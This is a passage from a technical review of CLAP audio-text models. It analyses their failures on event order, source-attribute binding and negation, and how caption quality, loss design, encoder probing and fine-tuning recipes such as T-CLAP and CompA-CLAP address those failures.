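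### Binding scores

The table gives the results in per cent. The last row shows the model Ghosh and colleagues trained with ordinary contrastive learning, without special training on structure.

| | Text score | Audio score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.8 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| MS-CLAP 2022 | 33.3 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| LAION-CLAP | 34.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Ghosh and colleagues' own CLAP | 42.4 | 20.5 | 14.8 |

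Every model's text score on this benchmark is above chance, so Ghosh and colleagues' statement that every model does worse than chance holds only for the audio and group scores. LAION-CLAP's text score is almost 10 points above chance, more than the sampling error of about 6 points for 200 items. A model gets no credit for always preferring the same caption, so LAION-CLAP must have some sensitivity to which source goes with which sound.

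LAION-CLAP's audio score of 6.5% means that it found the right recording for both captions in about 13 of the 200 items, which is far too few to be useful for search. Even CompA-CLAP, which Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned on structure, scored slightly below chance at 22.5%.

The gap between text and audio scores is wider than on event order, where LAION-CLAP scored 24.0% on text and 9.25% on audio. One possible reason is that some combinations of source and sound are much more common than others. For example, one recording might have a crying baby and a talking man, and another a babbling baby and a crying man. Both captions mention a baby, a man, crying and talking, and CLAP's training data probably pairs these words far more often with the first kind of recording. If so, the first recording would score higher than the second with both captions. The item would then fail on audio, and a search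 for the second scene would return the first recording.

Poor sound recognition may also contribute to the failures. On CompA-order, CompA-CLAP had a group score of 63.8% when the items combined speech with land animals, but only 10.1% when they combined speech with other human sounds. Similar sounds are evidently much harder for it to tell apart, and CompA-attribute contains many of them. A tester can check recognition by giving the model each sound alone. If it can't tell a baby's laugh from a man's in separate recordings, its failure on a mixture of the two isn't evidence about binding.

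### How much the synthetic recordings matter

Ghosh and colleagues give two different accounts of the audio in CompA-attribute. In the main text, they write that they generated it with WavJourney and that experts checked it. In the appendix, they write that they used WavJourney only where real recordings were lacking, and that about a quarter of the audio is synthetic.

The appendix is more consistent with the paper's other figures. CompA has about 1,300 recordings, including 400 in CompA-attribute. If a quarter of those 400 were synthetic, about 92% of CompA would be real, which is consistent with the statement that more than 90% of it comes from AudioSet. If all 400 were synthetic, only 69% would be real.

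Synthetic audio still limits what the scores can show. Ghosh and colleagues found that text-to-audio systems, including WavJourney, struggled with scenes with several events and often left some out, so the results depend on the experts' checks. A generated recording of a crying man may also have artefacts that real recordings don't. Annotators generated audio for the combinations they couldn't find, so the synthetic items are probably the most unusual scenes.

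The available comparison gives no sign that synthetic audio causes the failure. LAION-CLAP scored 38.4% on text and 8.9% on audio for the synthetic items, slightly better than on the rest, and people also did slightly better on them. But there are only about 50 synthetic items, so the sampling error is more than 10 points.

The published comparison also mistakenly lists the same scores for real recordings as for the whole benchmark, which is impossible if the synthetic quarter scored higher. If these scores are for the whole benchmark, LAION-CLAP's scores on real recordings work out to about 33.6% for text and 5.7% for audio, which leads to the same conclusion.

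### Loudness, distance, pitch and emotion

A model can only bind a quality to a source if it can recognise the quality, and models often can't. In 2022, Elizalde and colleagues tested whether MS-CLAP could name the emotion in a voice. With six emotions to choose from, it was right 17.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. With eight, it was right 16.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A binding test with "an angry man and a sad woman" would therefore mostly measure the model's failure to recognise anger.

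Audio language models judge distance poorly. When Abdoli and colleagues gave five of them recordings of water running far from the microphone, the models labelled 57% to 83% of the recordings as close.

A model can also seem to recognise a quality when it has only learned which sounds usually have it. LTU's training data always described ambulance sirens as high-pitched, so the answer "high" might have come from the word "siren". LTU's developers lowered the pitch of 53 siren recordings and asked the model for the pitch of each. Its answers followed the actual pitch, which suggests that LTU detects pitch from the audio. The same edit would work for CLAP, with "a high-pitched siren" and "a low-pitched siren" as the captions.

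Loudness is the easiest quality to test for binding because it requires no rare recordings. A tester can mix the same dog and car sounds twice, once with the dog 12 decibels louder and once with the car 12 decibels louder. "A loud dog and a quiet car" describes the first mix, and "a quiet dog and a loud car" describes the second. Both mixes should have the same overall volume, and the quieter sound must remain clearly audible. If the model recognises both sounds in each mix but can't match the captions to the mixes, recognition of the sources isn't the problem. The tester should also try "a loud dog" and "a quiet dog" on recordings of the dog alone, to check that the model responds to loudness at all.

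## Where the information is lost: captions, training objective or encoders

A CLAP model could miss structure because its training captions rarely describe it, its training objective does not reward it, or an encoder discards it before the model compares audio and text. Each cause needs a different fix. An experimenter can separate the causes by changing one part of the system and keeping the rest fixed.

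| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | Correct and rebalance the captions, but keep the loss and the encoders | The retrained model tells minimal pairs apart |
| Objective | Add altered captions to the loss, but keep the recordings and the encoders | The model tells minimal pairs apart only with the new loss |
| Encoders | Freeze the encoders and train a classifier to read the property from each vector | The classifier fails on the audio vectors, the text vectors or both |

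More than one cause can be at work, and the answer may differ between properties. Researchers have studied event order most closely.

### Timing in the captions

In *Dissecting Temporal Understanding in Text-to-Audio Retrieval*, Oncescu, Henriques and Koepke (2024) counted the timing words in AudioCaps and Clotho. In AudioCaps, "followed by" and "then" are the most common, and "as" and "while" are nearly as common. Almost no captions contain "before" or "preceded by", probably because people describe sounds in the order they hear them. Clotho's captions mostly describe simultaneous sounds, and fewer than 15% put sounds in sequence. A model trained on these captions therefore has few examples in which the order of mention differs from the order of events.

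Oncescu and colleagues also checked whether the captions describe timing correctly, using the start and stop times that an earlier project had marked for each sound in part of AudioCaps. They gave GPT-4 these times with 4,974 captions and had it label each one correct, incomplete or wrong. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Captions containing | Correct | Incomplete | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
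| Any wording | 77.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| "as" | 75.3 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| "while" | 72.0 | 15.4 | 12.6 |
| "then" | 62.1 | 15.9 | 22.0 |
| "followed by" | 60.6 | 15.3 | 24.1 |
| "before" | 58.8 | 9.8 | 31.4 |
| "after" | 54.5 | 6.1 | 39.4 |

About 23% of the captions are incomplete or wrong, and captions that state an order are wrong about twice as often as captions that state an overlap. The percentages for "before" and "after" are less certain because they could come from as few as 51 and 33 captions.

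The researchers checked 40 of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with 85% of them. With so few checks, its true accuracy could be between about 71% and 93%. It was too lenient in most of the cases it got wrong, so the real share of faulty captions may be above 23%.

Many of the faults come from sounds that partly overlap. If a bird sings for the first six seconds and a dog barks from the fourth second to the tenth, one annotator may write "as" and another "followed by". Both are defensible, but a model trained on both terms for the same kind of recording has little chance to learn the difference between them.

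Even so, errors on this scale probably can't explain chance-level scores. About three quarters of the "followed by" captions are not wrong, so a model that used them should learn at least a weak preference for the right order.

### Captions written from keyword lists

Roughly three quarters of LAION-CLAP's largest training set consists of captions that a language model wrote from AudioSet's labels. ChatGPT wrote the captions in WavCaps, another large collection, in the same way. Where these captions use "then", the language model guessed the order of the sounds.

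No published experiment appears to have measured how much harm this does. The closest evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues' ordinary CLAP, which was trained on captions based on time-stamped labels and had a higher text score on order than LAION-CLAP, but the two models also have different text encoders. A cleaner test would be to train one model twice on the same labels, once with freely worded captions and once with captions that join the sounds only with "and". If the second version did better on minimal pairs, the invented order words would be the cause.

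For music, Cheng and Lerch suspect that short captions are part of the problem, because much of the training data pairs audio with tags or brief phrases. They did not test this.

### Better captions, then a new loss

Oncescu and colleagues tested whether better captions improve a model's handling of event order. They started with a model that has the same design as CLAP, with an HTSAT audio encoder and a BERT text encoder, and was already trained on WavCaps, AudioCaps and Clotho. They fine-tuned it on AudioCaps with either the original captions or reworded ones that use order words such as "followed by", "before" and "after" more evenly. For example, "Bird singing followed by dog barking" could become "Bird singing before dog barking" or "Dog barking after bird singing". The recordings and the meaning of the captions stayed the same.

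They also built SynCaps, a synthetic collection without timing errors. Each clip joins two five-second sounds from ESC-50 in an arbitrary order, and a fixed rule produces the caption. The collection has 4,400 training clips and 485 test clips, and none of the test sounds occur in training.

The last change was an extra loss that compares captions only with other captions. Each caption that states an order gets two rewordings with the same meaning and two with the opposite meaning. For a batch of $N$ captions, the loss is

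$$L_{tt} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\max\left(0,\ \alpha - s(t_n, t_{k}^{+}) + s(t_n, t_{k}^{-})\right)$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $t_n$ is the original caption, $t_k^{+}$ is a rewording with the same meaning, and $t_k^{-}$ is one with the opposite meaning. The margin $\alpha$ is 0.2. If $t_k^{+}$ has a similarity of 0.90 to the original and $t_k^{-}$ has 0.98, the comparison adds 0.28 to the sum. It adds nothing once the similarity of $t_k^{+}$ is at least 0.2 higher than that of $t_k^{-}$. The total loss is the ordinary contrastive loss plus ten times $L_{tt}$.

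The researchers tested the models with captions made false in two ways. One swaps the sounds and keeps the order word, so "birds singing before dog barks" becomes "dog barks before birds singing". The other leaves the sounds in place and reverses the order word, giving "birds singing after dog barks". A model that represents order should retrieve the original clip less often with either version. The table gives text-to-audio R@1 in per cent. For AudioCaps and Clotho, it covers only test items whose captions state an order.

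| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Loss | True caption | Sounds swapped | Order word reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | AudioCaps | Ordinary | 50.1 | 44.1 | 49.1 |
| AudioCaps | Reworded AudioCaps | Ordinary | 48.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Reworded AudioCaps | Reworded AudioCaps | Ordinary | 50.7 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| Reworded AudioCaps | Reworded AudioCaps | With $L_{tt}$ | 48.3 | 39.4 | 38.4 |
| Clotho | Clotho | Ordinary | 30.8 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
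| Clotho | Clotho | With $L_{tt}$ | 30.0 | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| SynCaps | SynCaps | Ordinary | 67.2 | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| SynCaps | SynCaps | With $L_{tt}$ | 69.4 | 40.6 | 44.3 |

In the first row, swapping the sounds lowers R@1 by six points, but reversing the order word lowers it by only one. A model would show this pattern if it treated the first sound mentioned as the first to happen. The same rule may explain Wu and colleagues' results. The rule no longer helps on the reworded test captions, and the difference almost disappears.

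Training on the reworded captions produces a drop of about four points for both kinds of false caption, so the balance of the captions matters. The new loss roughly doubles that drop.

SynCaps gives the clearest evidence that the captions are not the whole explanation. Its captions are accurate and the order of its events is arbitrary, yet the model trained with the ordinary loss does equally well with true and false captions. When the model is trained on the same recordings with the new loss, false captions lower R@1 by 25 to 29 points.

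This test can miss a slight sensitivity to order, though. R@1 changes only if another clip overtakes the right one in the ranking, and the pool wasn't designed to include each scene with its events in reverse order. Wu and colleagues compared the two captions directly and found that their Transformer version learned something about order from the ordinary loss after training on 50,000 spliced pairs. The SynCaps model may also have learned a weak preference that R@1 doesn't show, or 4,400 clips may have been too few to learn one.

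The new loss lowers retrieval accuracy on natural recordings. Over the full test sets, text-to-audio R@1 fell from 43.5% to 42.0% on reworded AudioCaps and from 18.8% to 18.2% on Clotho. Audio-to-text R@1 on Clotho fell by almost three points.

### Why an ordinary batch doesn't teach order

The contrastive loss from the first section explains how a model can train on accurate captions and still not learn order. Suppose a model is blind to order, so it gives a caption and its reversed twin the same vector. Take a batch of 1,024 pairs in which one clip scores 0.5 with its own caption and 0.2 with each of the others, at a temperature of 0.02. With the clip held fixed, its term in the loss is

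$$-\log\frac{e^{0.5/0.02}}{e^{0.5/0.02} + 1023\,e^{0.2/0.02}} \approx 0.0003$$

This term can't fall below zero, so learning about order could reduce it by at most 0.0003. The model has already ruled out all the other captions by the sounds they mention.

Now add the reversed twin to the batch. The blind model gives both captions the same score $s$, so the term becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{s/\tau}}{e^{s/\tau} + e^{s/\tau} + \dots} \ \geq\ \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

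The dots stand for the other captions, which can only increase the loss. Unless the model distinguishes the two captions, the true one gets at most half the probability, whatever the temperature and however well the model recognises sounds. The loss on this comparison then can't fall below log 2.

Small random differences between the captions' vectors don't lower the average loss either. If the true caption scores $h$ higher than its twin, the loss on those two captions alone is $\log(1 + e^{-h/\tau})$. This loss is convex in $h$, so if the margins $h$ average zero, the average loss is at least $\log 2$.

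If a reversed caption has no recording of its own, a model may learn to recognise it by its odd wording, without using the audio. Adding a recording that matches the reversed caption prevents this. If the audio encoder gives both recordings the same vector, the softmax probabilities of the two captions can't add up to more than 1, so the average loss over the two recordings is again at least log 2. Both encoders have to represent the order to get below that.

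In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that image-text models can reach a low training loss by matching words alone, because the usual image collections contain few captions that use the same words in different arrangements. Retrieval accuracy barely fell when they shuffled the words of the captions, or cut the images into pieces and rearranged them. They then fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions and similar-looking images in each batch. Its accuracy at choosing between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" rose from 63% to 81%.

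Random batches from SynCaps would rarely contain both a caption and its reverse. Fifty kinds of sound make 2,450 ordered pairs, so in a random batch of 128, for example, the reverse of a given caption would appear only about 5% of the time. The extra loss supplies the comparison with the reversed caption for every caption that states an order.

### The objective and negation

Negation poses an additional problem because a caption can match a recording perfectly without ruling out any sound. In *Know-Thy-Not*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for images, using an idealised model in which each concept has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. An image has a positive amount $\alpha$ of each concept it shows and zero of the rest. A text has a coefficient $\beta$ for each concept, and this coefficient can be negative.

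Applied to sound, the query "rain without thunder" should score higher with plain rain than with a thunderstorm. If the two recordings differ only in the thunder, the difference in their scores is

$$s(\text{rain}) - s(\text{thunderstorm}) = -\alpha_{\text{thunder}}\,\beta_{\text{thunder}}$$

The query therefore needs a negative coefficient for thunder. But every recording that matches the caption has zero thunder, so changing that coefficient doesn't affect the caption's similarity to its true matches. With vectors of length 1, the best fit to those matches has a coefficient of zero, which leaves thunder out of the query.

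This result covers only the part of the loss that pulls true pairs together. The other part pushes mismatched pairs apart, so a thunderstorm recording in the same batch would push the coefficient below zero. Kim and colleagues argue that training with such examples tends to shift all negated captions in the same way, whatever they deny. That fits the collapse in ConCLIP described earlier, but a single vector can still reject a sound. Subtracting enough of the forbidden sound's vector from the query, as in Kuan and Lee's steering method, makes the coefficient negative.

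The analysis predicts that a theoretically optimal encoder would ignore a negated sound, but Kuan and Lee found that LAION-CLAP gives slightly higher scores to recordings that contain it. Too few negations in the training captions could explain the difference. If "thunder" almost always appears with recordings of thunder, training does little to lower the word's weight after "without".

For music, Vasilakis and colleagues also blame the training objective. Inserting negated tags had a weaker effect than their dissimilarity loss, which they attribute to contrastive learning, because it matches true pairs and takes little account of how wrong a negated caption is.

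### What the encoders keep

Averaging over time loses the order of events if an encoder's features represent only the sound at each moment, but not if they also represent when it occurs. For example, if the four features are early dog, late dog, early car and late car, a dog followed by a car averages to (½, 0, 0, ½) and a car followed by a dog averages to (0, ½, ½, 0). These two vectors are at right angles.

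A transformer can produce such features because attention lets each moment's representation depend on its position and on the rest of the clip, whereas in a convolutional network it depends only on a limited stretch around that moment. This difference is probably why training on spliced recordings helped Wu and colleagues' transformer version but not their pooled model.

The SynCaps results show that HTSAT can also encode event order in its vector. The true and false captions name the same two sounds, and the order in each clip is arbitrary, so the wording alone doesn't reveal which caption is true. If the audio vector contained no order, both captions would retrieve the clip about equally often. With the extra loss they don't, even though that loss uses only text. It separates the two captions, and the ordinary loss then pulls each recording towards its own caption. LAION-CLAP also uses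 HTSAT, so its architecture shouldn't prevent it from learning the order of two events. But its existing vectors may not contain that order, because fine-tuning may have added it in the SynCaps experiments.

Cheng and Lerch conclude that the failure is already present in the text vector, because the distances between swapped captions are small. But a small shift can still carry the information if it is consistent, and testing for this requires training a classifier on the vectors.

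### Binding information that CLIP's comparison misses

In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026) trained such classifiers for CLIP, using synthetic images of two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP's accuracy in choosing between the right caption and one with the colours swapped was close to chance.

They then froze CLIP and trained linear probes for each kind of object. A linear probe is a classifier that computes weighted sums of a vector's components. For example, one probe predicted a cube's colour from the image vector alone, and another predicted it from the text vector alone. The test scenes used combinations of object and colour that were not in the probes' training data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the probes in the middle columns and the remedy described below in the last.

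| Test images | CLIP: right caption over swapped one | Image probe | Text probe | Right caption after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (CLEVR) | 58 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| Two animals, colour tied to position (PUG:SPAR) | 53 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Two animals, any colour in any position (PUG:SPARE) | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |

The paper's chance level for the shapes is 12%, one colour in eight, which is too low a baseline. A probe that can detect which two colours are in the scene, but not which object has which, can guess between them and be right about 56% of the time. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to list the colours without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The high text figure suggests that the control encoder still kept some information about which colour belonged to which object. Probes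 on CLIP's own vectors did clearly better for both images and text.

As scenes gained more objects, the text probes' accuracy stayed above 80%, while the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%. In another test, a classifier on the image vectors had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, although CLIP with captions was at chance.

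Both vectors can contain the binding while their cosine misses it, because the two encoders can store it in different components. For example, if the text encoder stores it in the second component and the image encoder in the third, the right and swapped captions could be (1, 0.2, 0) and (1, −0.2, 0), and the image (1, 0, 0.2). Both captions have a dot product of 1 with the image, so they tie. A probe can read the binding from either vector, but the dot product multiplies each component only by its counterpart, and here the counterpart of each binding component is zero.

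The remedy, LABCLIP, is a single matrix $A$ that transforms the text vector before the comparison:

$$s(x,t) = f_{\text{image}}(x) \cdot A f_{\text{text}}(t)$$

In the example, $A$ would move the second component to the third place, so the right caption would score 1.04 and the swapped one 0.96. Koishigarina and colleagues start with the identity matrix and train it with the contrastive loss and swapped captions, keeping both encoders frozen. The scores in the table's last column come close to those of a fully fine-tuned CLIP.

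For real photographs, the researchers also trained the matrix without swapped captions, which tests the log 2 argument directly. The scores are again in per cent.

| | Chance | CLIP | Matrix, ordinary batches | Matrix, swapped captions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in real photographs | 50 | 63 | 64 | 69 |
| Relations in real photographs | 50 | 63 | 59 | 82 |
| Original caption among five word orders | 20 | 48 | 32 | 81 |

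The matrix brings no real improvement with ordinary batches, except on the coloured shapes, where it does as well without added swaps as with them. Two coloured shapes can be combined in only 192 ways, so a batch of a few hundred captions will usually contain a caption's swapped twin by chance.

However, the matrix trained on photographs lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 56% to 46%. The matrix also must be trained on each pairing. It scored only 1.29% on an earlier benchmark that withholds some pairings from training, so that no training scene contains a brown cube, for instance.

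### The missing experiment for audio

No one appears to have published the same test for CLAP. Cheng and Lerch cite the CLIP result but train no probes. Martel et al. probe CLAP's audio vectors for low-level acoustic attributes, but not for whether a vector links an attribute to the right source. The earlier work they cite is mixed even on single attributes. One study found that stronger audio effects move CLAP's vectors along consistent paths, while another argues that the vectors fail to quantify noise or reverberation.

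The experiment would take little compute, because it only needs vectors from a frozen model. For event order, a researcher could splice pairs of sounds in both orders and train a probe for each kind of sound to predict whether it comes first or second, where chance accuracy is 50%. The captions should include both "a dog barks before a man speaks" and "a man speaks after a dog barks", or the text probe could succeed by using the order of mention. The probes should be tested on recordings and pairs of sounds that they were not trained on.

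If both probes succeed, the researcher can train a matrix like LABCLIP's and test it on CompA-order. If the score improves, existing audio databases could stay as they are, because the matrix changes only the text vectors. If the audio probe stays at chance, the order is probably missing from the audio vector, though a linear probe can miss information that a more complex classifier would find. The same design works for binding, using the loud dog and quiet car from the previous section, and for counts, using the repeated barks.

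### Which explanation fits which property

The training objective is the best-supported explanation for why event order is lost. SynCaps removed the faults in the captions, but the model remained insensitive to order until it was trained on the same recordings with a new loss function. Unbalanced captions make the problem worse and seem to teach the order-of-mention rule. The encoder is a barrier in pooled convolutional models, but HTSAT can represent the order of two events.

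CLAP probably fails on negation for two reasons. The training objective does little to make a model lower the score when the audio contains a sound that the text says is absent, and the lack of captions that say a sound is absent may explain why CLAP raises the score instead. This explanation is less certain than the conclusion about event order, because the theory behind it is idealised and comes from work on images.

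For attribute binding, the best evidence also comes from images, and it suggests that the information is lost when the two vectors are compared. This may not hold for audio, because sounds overlap in a recording and image probes did worse as scenes became more crowded. Ghosh and colleagues describe an acute shortage of openly available recordings that combine sounds in the necessary ways, so there might be too little data to train with a better loss.

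No experiment has separated the possible causes of CLAP's failure on counts. Xu and colleagues, whose work Oncescu and colleagues discuss, claim that common captions leave out how often a sound occurs. If so, the captions are the first thing to check. Microsoft's supervised result shows that an audio encoder can learn to count speakers, so the architecture is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

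## Retraining the model to notice structure

Ordinary training batches rarely contain a caption with its events in reverse order, so the most direct fix is to write such captions and train on them. Several groups have done this, usually by fine-tuning an existing CLAP model. Their models beat ordinary CLAP on tests of event order, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because some groups changed several things at once, and some tested their model on clips and captions made in the same way as its training data.

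### The T-CLAP recipe

Yuan and colleagues built T-CLAP from LAION-CLAP and kept its HTSAT and RoBERTa encoders. The recipe has four steps:

1. Join sounds from ESC-50 into 50,000 ten-second clips. Turn the labels into a caption with a phrase such as "followed by" or "and then", and swap the sounds to get a wrong caption.
2. Have a language model such as ChatGPT find the events in the AudioCaps and Clotho captions and rewrite each caption with the events in a different order.
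3. Add 1.9 million ordinary pairs from Auto-ACD, a collection whose captions a language model wrote from sound and pictures. These pairs have no reversed captions and serve to preserve the model's retrieval ability.
4. Fine-tune for 30,000 steps in batches of 512, using the ordinary contrastive loss plus half of an extra loss on the reversed captions.

Each of the two kinds of reversed caption makes up for a weakness in the other. ChatGPT's are more varied, but many of them use "first" or separate the events with commas, and Yuan and colleagues found that the model overfitted to these patterns. The captions for the joined clips are repetitive but don't contain these patterns.

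The extra loss compares each clip's true caption with its reversed one:

$$L_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{E_i^a\cdot E_i^t}}{e^{E_i^a\cdot E_i^t}+e^{E_i^a\cdot E_{\hat i}^t}}$$

Here $E_i^a$, $E_i^t$ and $E_{\hat i}^t$ are the vectors of the clip, the true caption and the reversed caption. If the true caption scores $h$ higher than the reversed one, the clip adds $\log(1+e^{-h})$ to the loss. Unlike the ordinary contrastive loss, this formula has no temperature. The table shows the effect of adding a temperature of 0.07, a common starting value, for vectors of length 1.

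| Gap $h$ between the captions | Loss as printed | Loss with a temperature of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.215 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.0008 |
| 2 (the largest possible) | 0.127 | 0.000 |

With the temperature, a gap of 0.1 between the scores of the correct and reversed captions removes most of the loss, so training concentrates on the clips that the model still gets wrong. Without the temperature, the same gap lowers the loss by only 7%. The gradient for a clip whose two captions score equally is also 14 times smaller, although a larger weight on the extra loss could make up for that. Because the gradient barely shrinks as the gap grows, training keeps pushing the reversed caption away from clips that the model already gets right.

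That could have a side effect, because the reversed captions appear only in the extra loss and no other term keeps them close to recordings of the sounds they name. A caption with the right sounds in the wrong order could score lower than a caption about something else entirely, and a test that compares it only with the true caption would not show this. The printed formula may omit a temperature that the code includes, so anyone who reimplements T-CLAP should try the loss with and without it.

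### T-CLAP on its own order test

Yuan and colleagues also made a test of event order, T-Classify. One part checks whether a recording scores higher with its true caption than with a reversed one. The other checks whether a caption scores higher with the right recording than with one whose events are in a different order. Chance is 50% for both parts, and the table gives the results as percentages.

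| | Choosing the caption | Choosing the recording |
|---|---|---|
| MS-CLAP | 45.7 | 44.1 |
| LAION-CLAP | 56.2 | 53.2 |
| T-CLAP | 87.2 | 72.0 |

(The paper calls choosing the caption "Text-to-Audio" and choosing the recording "Audio-to-Text", the reverse of the usual meaning.)

The 87.2% probably overstates the model's grasp of order. The test combines joined clips with AudioCaps and Clotho, where people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, just as in training. A model that had learned to recognise ChatGPT's writing style could often pick the right caption without using the audio. The results on Clotho are especially doubtful because few of its captions put sounds in sequence. Unless Yuan and colleagues left out the captions that don't, many of the rewritten ones are either still true or wrong only because ChatGPT added an order. Having ChatGPT reword the true captions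 too would remove most of the stylistic clue.

The 72.0% is more convincing. Both recordings are compared with the same caption, so the model can't use the caption's style to choose between them and must have responded to the order of the sounds. However, this part uses only joined ESC-50 clips. The test recordings are new, but they come from the same 50 classes as the training clips and have the same kind of caption. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on artificial recordings limits how robustly the audio encoder can represent timing.

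T-CLAP also does better at choosing captions than at choosing recordings. Its training may explain the gap, because the loss compares two captions for one clip but never two recordings for one caption. The different test material could also explain it. Testing both choices on the same joined clips would settle the question.

### T-CLAP as the input to a generator

Yuan and colleagues trained the generator AudioLDM for 500,000 steps with LAION-CLAP supplying its text input, and again with T-CLAP. With T-CLAP, listeners' average rating for timing accuracy rose from 2.8 to 3.8, while that for overall quality rose from 3.5 to 3.7. Fréchet audio distance, which measures how far the generated audio as a whole is from real audio, improved from 2.5 to 1.8.

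The paper gives no margin of error, but a full-point difference on timing is large, and the ratings came from human listeners rather than another model. This suggests that T-CLAP's text vectors encode the order of events in a form that a generator can use.

A generator can learn to use small differences in the text vector, as a linear probe does, but those differences may have little effect on cosine similarity. T-CLAP's cosine similarity therefore might not rank finished clips correctly.

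The 1.9 million extra pairs complicate all these comparisons because LAION-CLAP did not train on them, and Yuan and colleagues report no version of T-CLAP trained on the same data without the extra loss. They credit the larger training set for a jump from 23.8% to 42.8% on VGGSound, a classification test with more than 300 classes. The reversed captions probably contributed more than the extra data to the jump on the order test, since Oncescu and colleagues' models learned so little about order from the ordinary loss, but only a control run could confirm that.

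### CompA-CLAP: hard negatives written by GPT-4

Ghosh and colleagues first trained an ordinary CLAP model on about 661,000 audio-text pairs, using the language model Flan-T5-large as the text encoder. They then fine-tuned it in two stages to produce CompA-CLAP.

The first stage uses about 100,000 audio-caption pairs. Most come from the part of AudioSet with time-stamped labels. GPT-4 turned the labels and times into captions, and two annotators corrected them. Ghosh and colleagues added clips with several events from AudioCaps and Clotho.

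GPT-4 also wrote the hard negatives, three per clip. It changed the order of events, replaced a preposition, or swapped which source makes which sound, turning "High pitched drilling followed by rustling" into "High pitched rustling followed by drilling". The prompt allowed a swap only if the result was plausible. A simpler program that exchanged words by part of speech produced captions such as "An infant train as a crying is talking", which a model could reject without using the audio.

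With $a_i$ for a clip's vector, $t_j$ for the captions in the batch and $t_{ik}^{\text{hard}}$ for the clip's own hard negatives, the loss for the clip is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{a_i\cdot t_j/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{3} e^{a_i\cdot t_{ik}^{\text{hard}}/\tau}}$$

A model that gives the true caption and its three negatives the same score can't get this loss below log 4, or about 1.39. With a single reversed caption, the limit was log 2.

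Training compares each clip with its own hard negatives, but not with those of other clips in the batch. Earlier work on images also used each hard negative as a wrong caption for every other image in the batch. Ghosh and colleagues argue that leaving out those comparisons focuses the training on composition. This is plausible because a model can usually reject another clip's negatives just from the sounds they mention. However, Ghosh and colleagues' ablations don't test this change on its own.

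The loss for a caption compares it with the recordings in the batch, as usual. It adds no recording with the events reversed.

To limit the damage to what the model already knew, Ghosh and colleagues trained only the last few layers.

### Some of the hard negatives are true

At least a few of GPT-4's "wrong" captions describe the recording correctly. For "Wood thumping then clanking followed by metal snapping", one is "The sound of metal snapping after wood thumping and clanking", which means the same thing. For a clip with static and clicking throughout, two of the three published "wrong" captions still describe both sounds as occurring together.

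Mistakenly penalising a correct caption that uses "after" reinforces the shortcut of assuming that the sound mentioned first happens first. This shortcut may also explain Wu and colleagues' results.

Ghosh and colleagues checked the quality of the negatives by comparing their similarity to the original captions with that of randomly chosen captions. This check can't catch a negative that is actually a correct paraphrase, because a paraphrase is also very similar to the original. A better check would be to have a person or a second language model label whether each negative contradicts the original caption.

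### Building scenes from labelled snippets

The second stage builds recordings of complex scenes from about 500,000 snippets cut from AudioSet, each containing one labelled sound. GPT-4 suggests plausible combinations of the labels, and a program joins or overlays up to four snippets to make each scene. This produced about 251,000 recordings.

Because the program knows how it built a scene, it can write true captions for the whole scene and for parts of it. For a scene with a hammer and a jet engine together, then a crackle, the captions have these meanings:

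| True captions | False captions |
|---|---|
| The hammer and the engine overlap, and the crackle follows | The hammer and the crackle overlap, and the engine follows |
| The crackle follows the engine | The engine follows the crackle |
| The hammer and the engine overlap | The engine follows the hammer |

Each clip has up to seven true captions and up to seven false ones. Some describe only part of the scene, which is meant to make learning easier, since a single altered caption for a complicated recording may give the model too little guidance. The true and false captions come from the same templates, so the model can't tell them apart by style.

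The loss for a clip with $P$ true captions $t_{ip}^{+}$ and $K$ false captions $t_{ik}^{-}$ is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{a_i\cdot t_{ip}^{+}}{\tau}+\log\left(\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{a_i\cdot t_j/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{a_i\cdot t_{ik}^{-}/\tau}\right)$$

The first term raises the average similarity of the true captions, and the second lowers the similarity of false captions and of captions that belong to other clips.

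### How much the starting model contributed

Ghosh and colleagues report that CompA-CLAP improves on CLAP by about 10 to 28 points. Those figures match its gains over LAION-CLAP, but CompA-CLAP started from a stronger model. The table separates the effect of the starting model from that of the retraining. Scores are in per cent, and the chance level for the group score on order is the corrected one.

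| | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Binding: text | Binding: audio | Binding: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 19.7 | 19.7 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| LAION-CLAP | 24.0 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 34.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Starting model | 33.8 | 15.8 | 11.5 | 42.4 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| Only hard negatives | 38.0 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 19.6 | 13.0 |
| Only built scenes | 36.3 | 31.5 | 20.2 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 11.4 |
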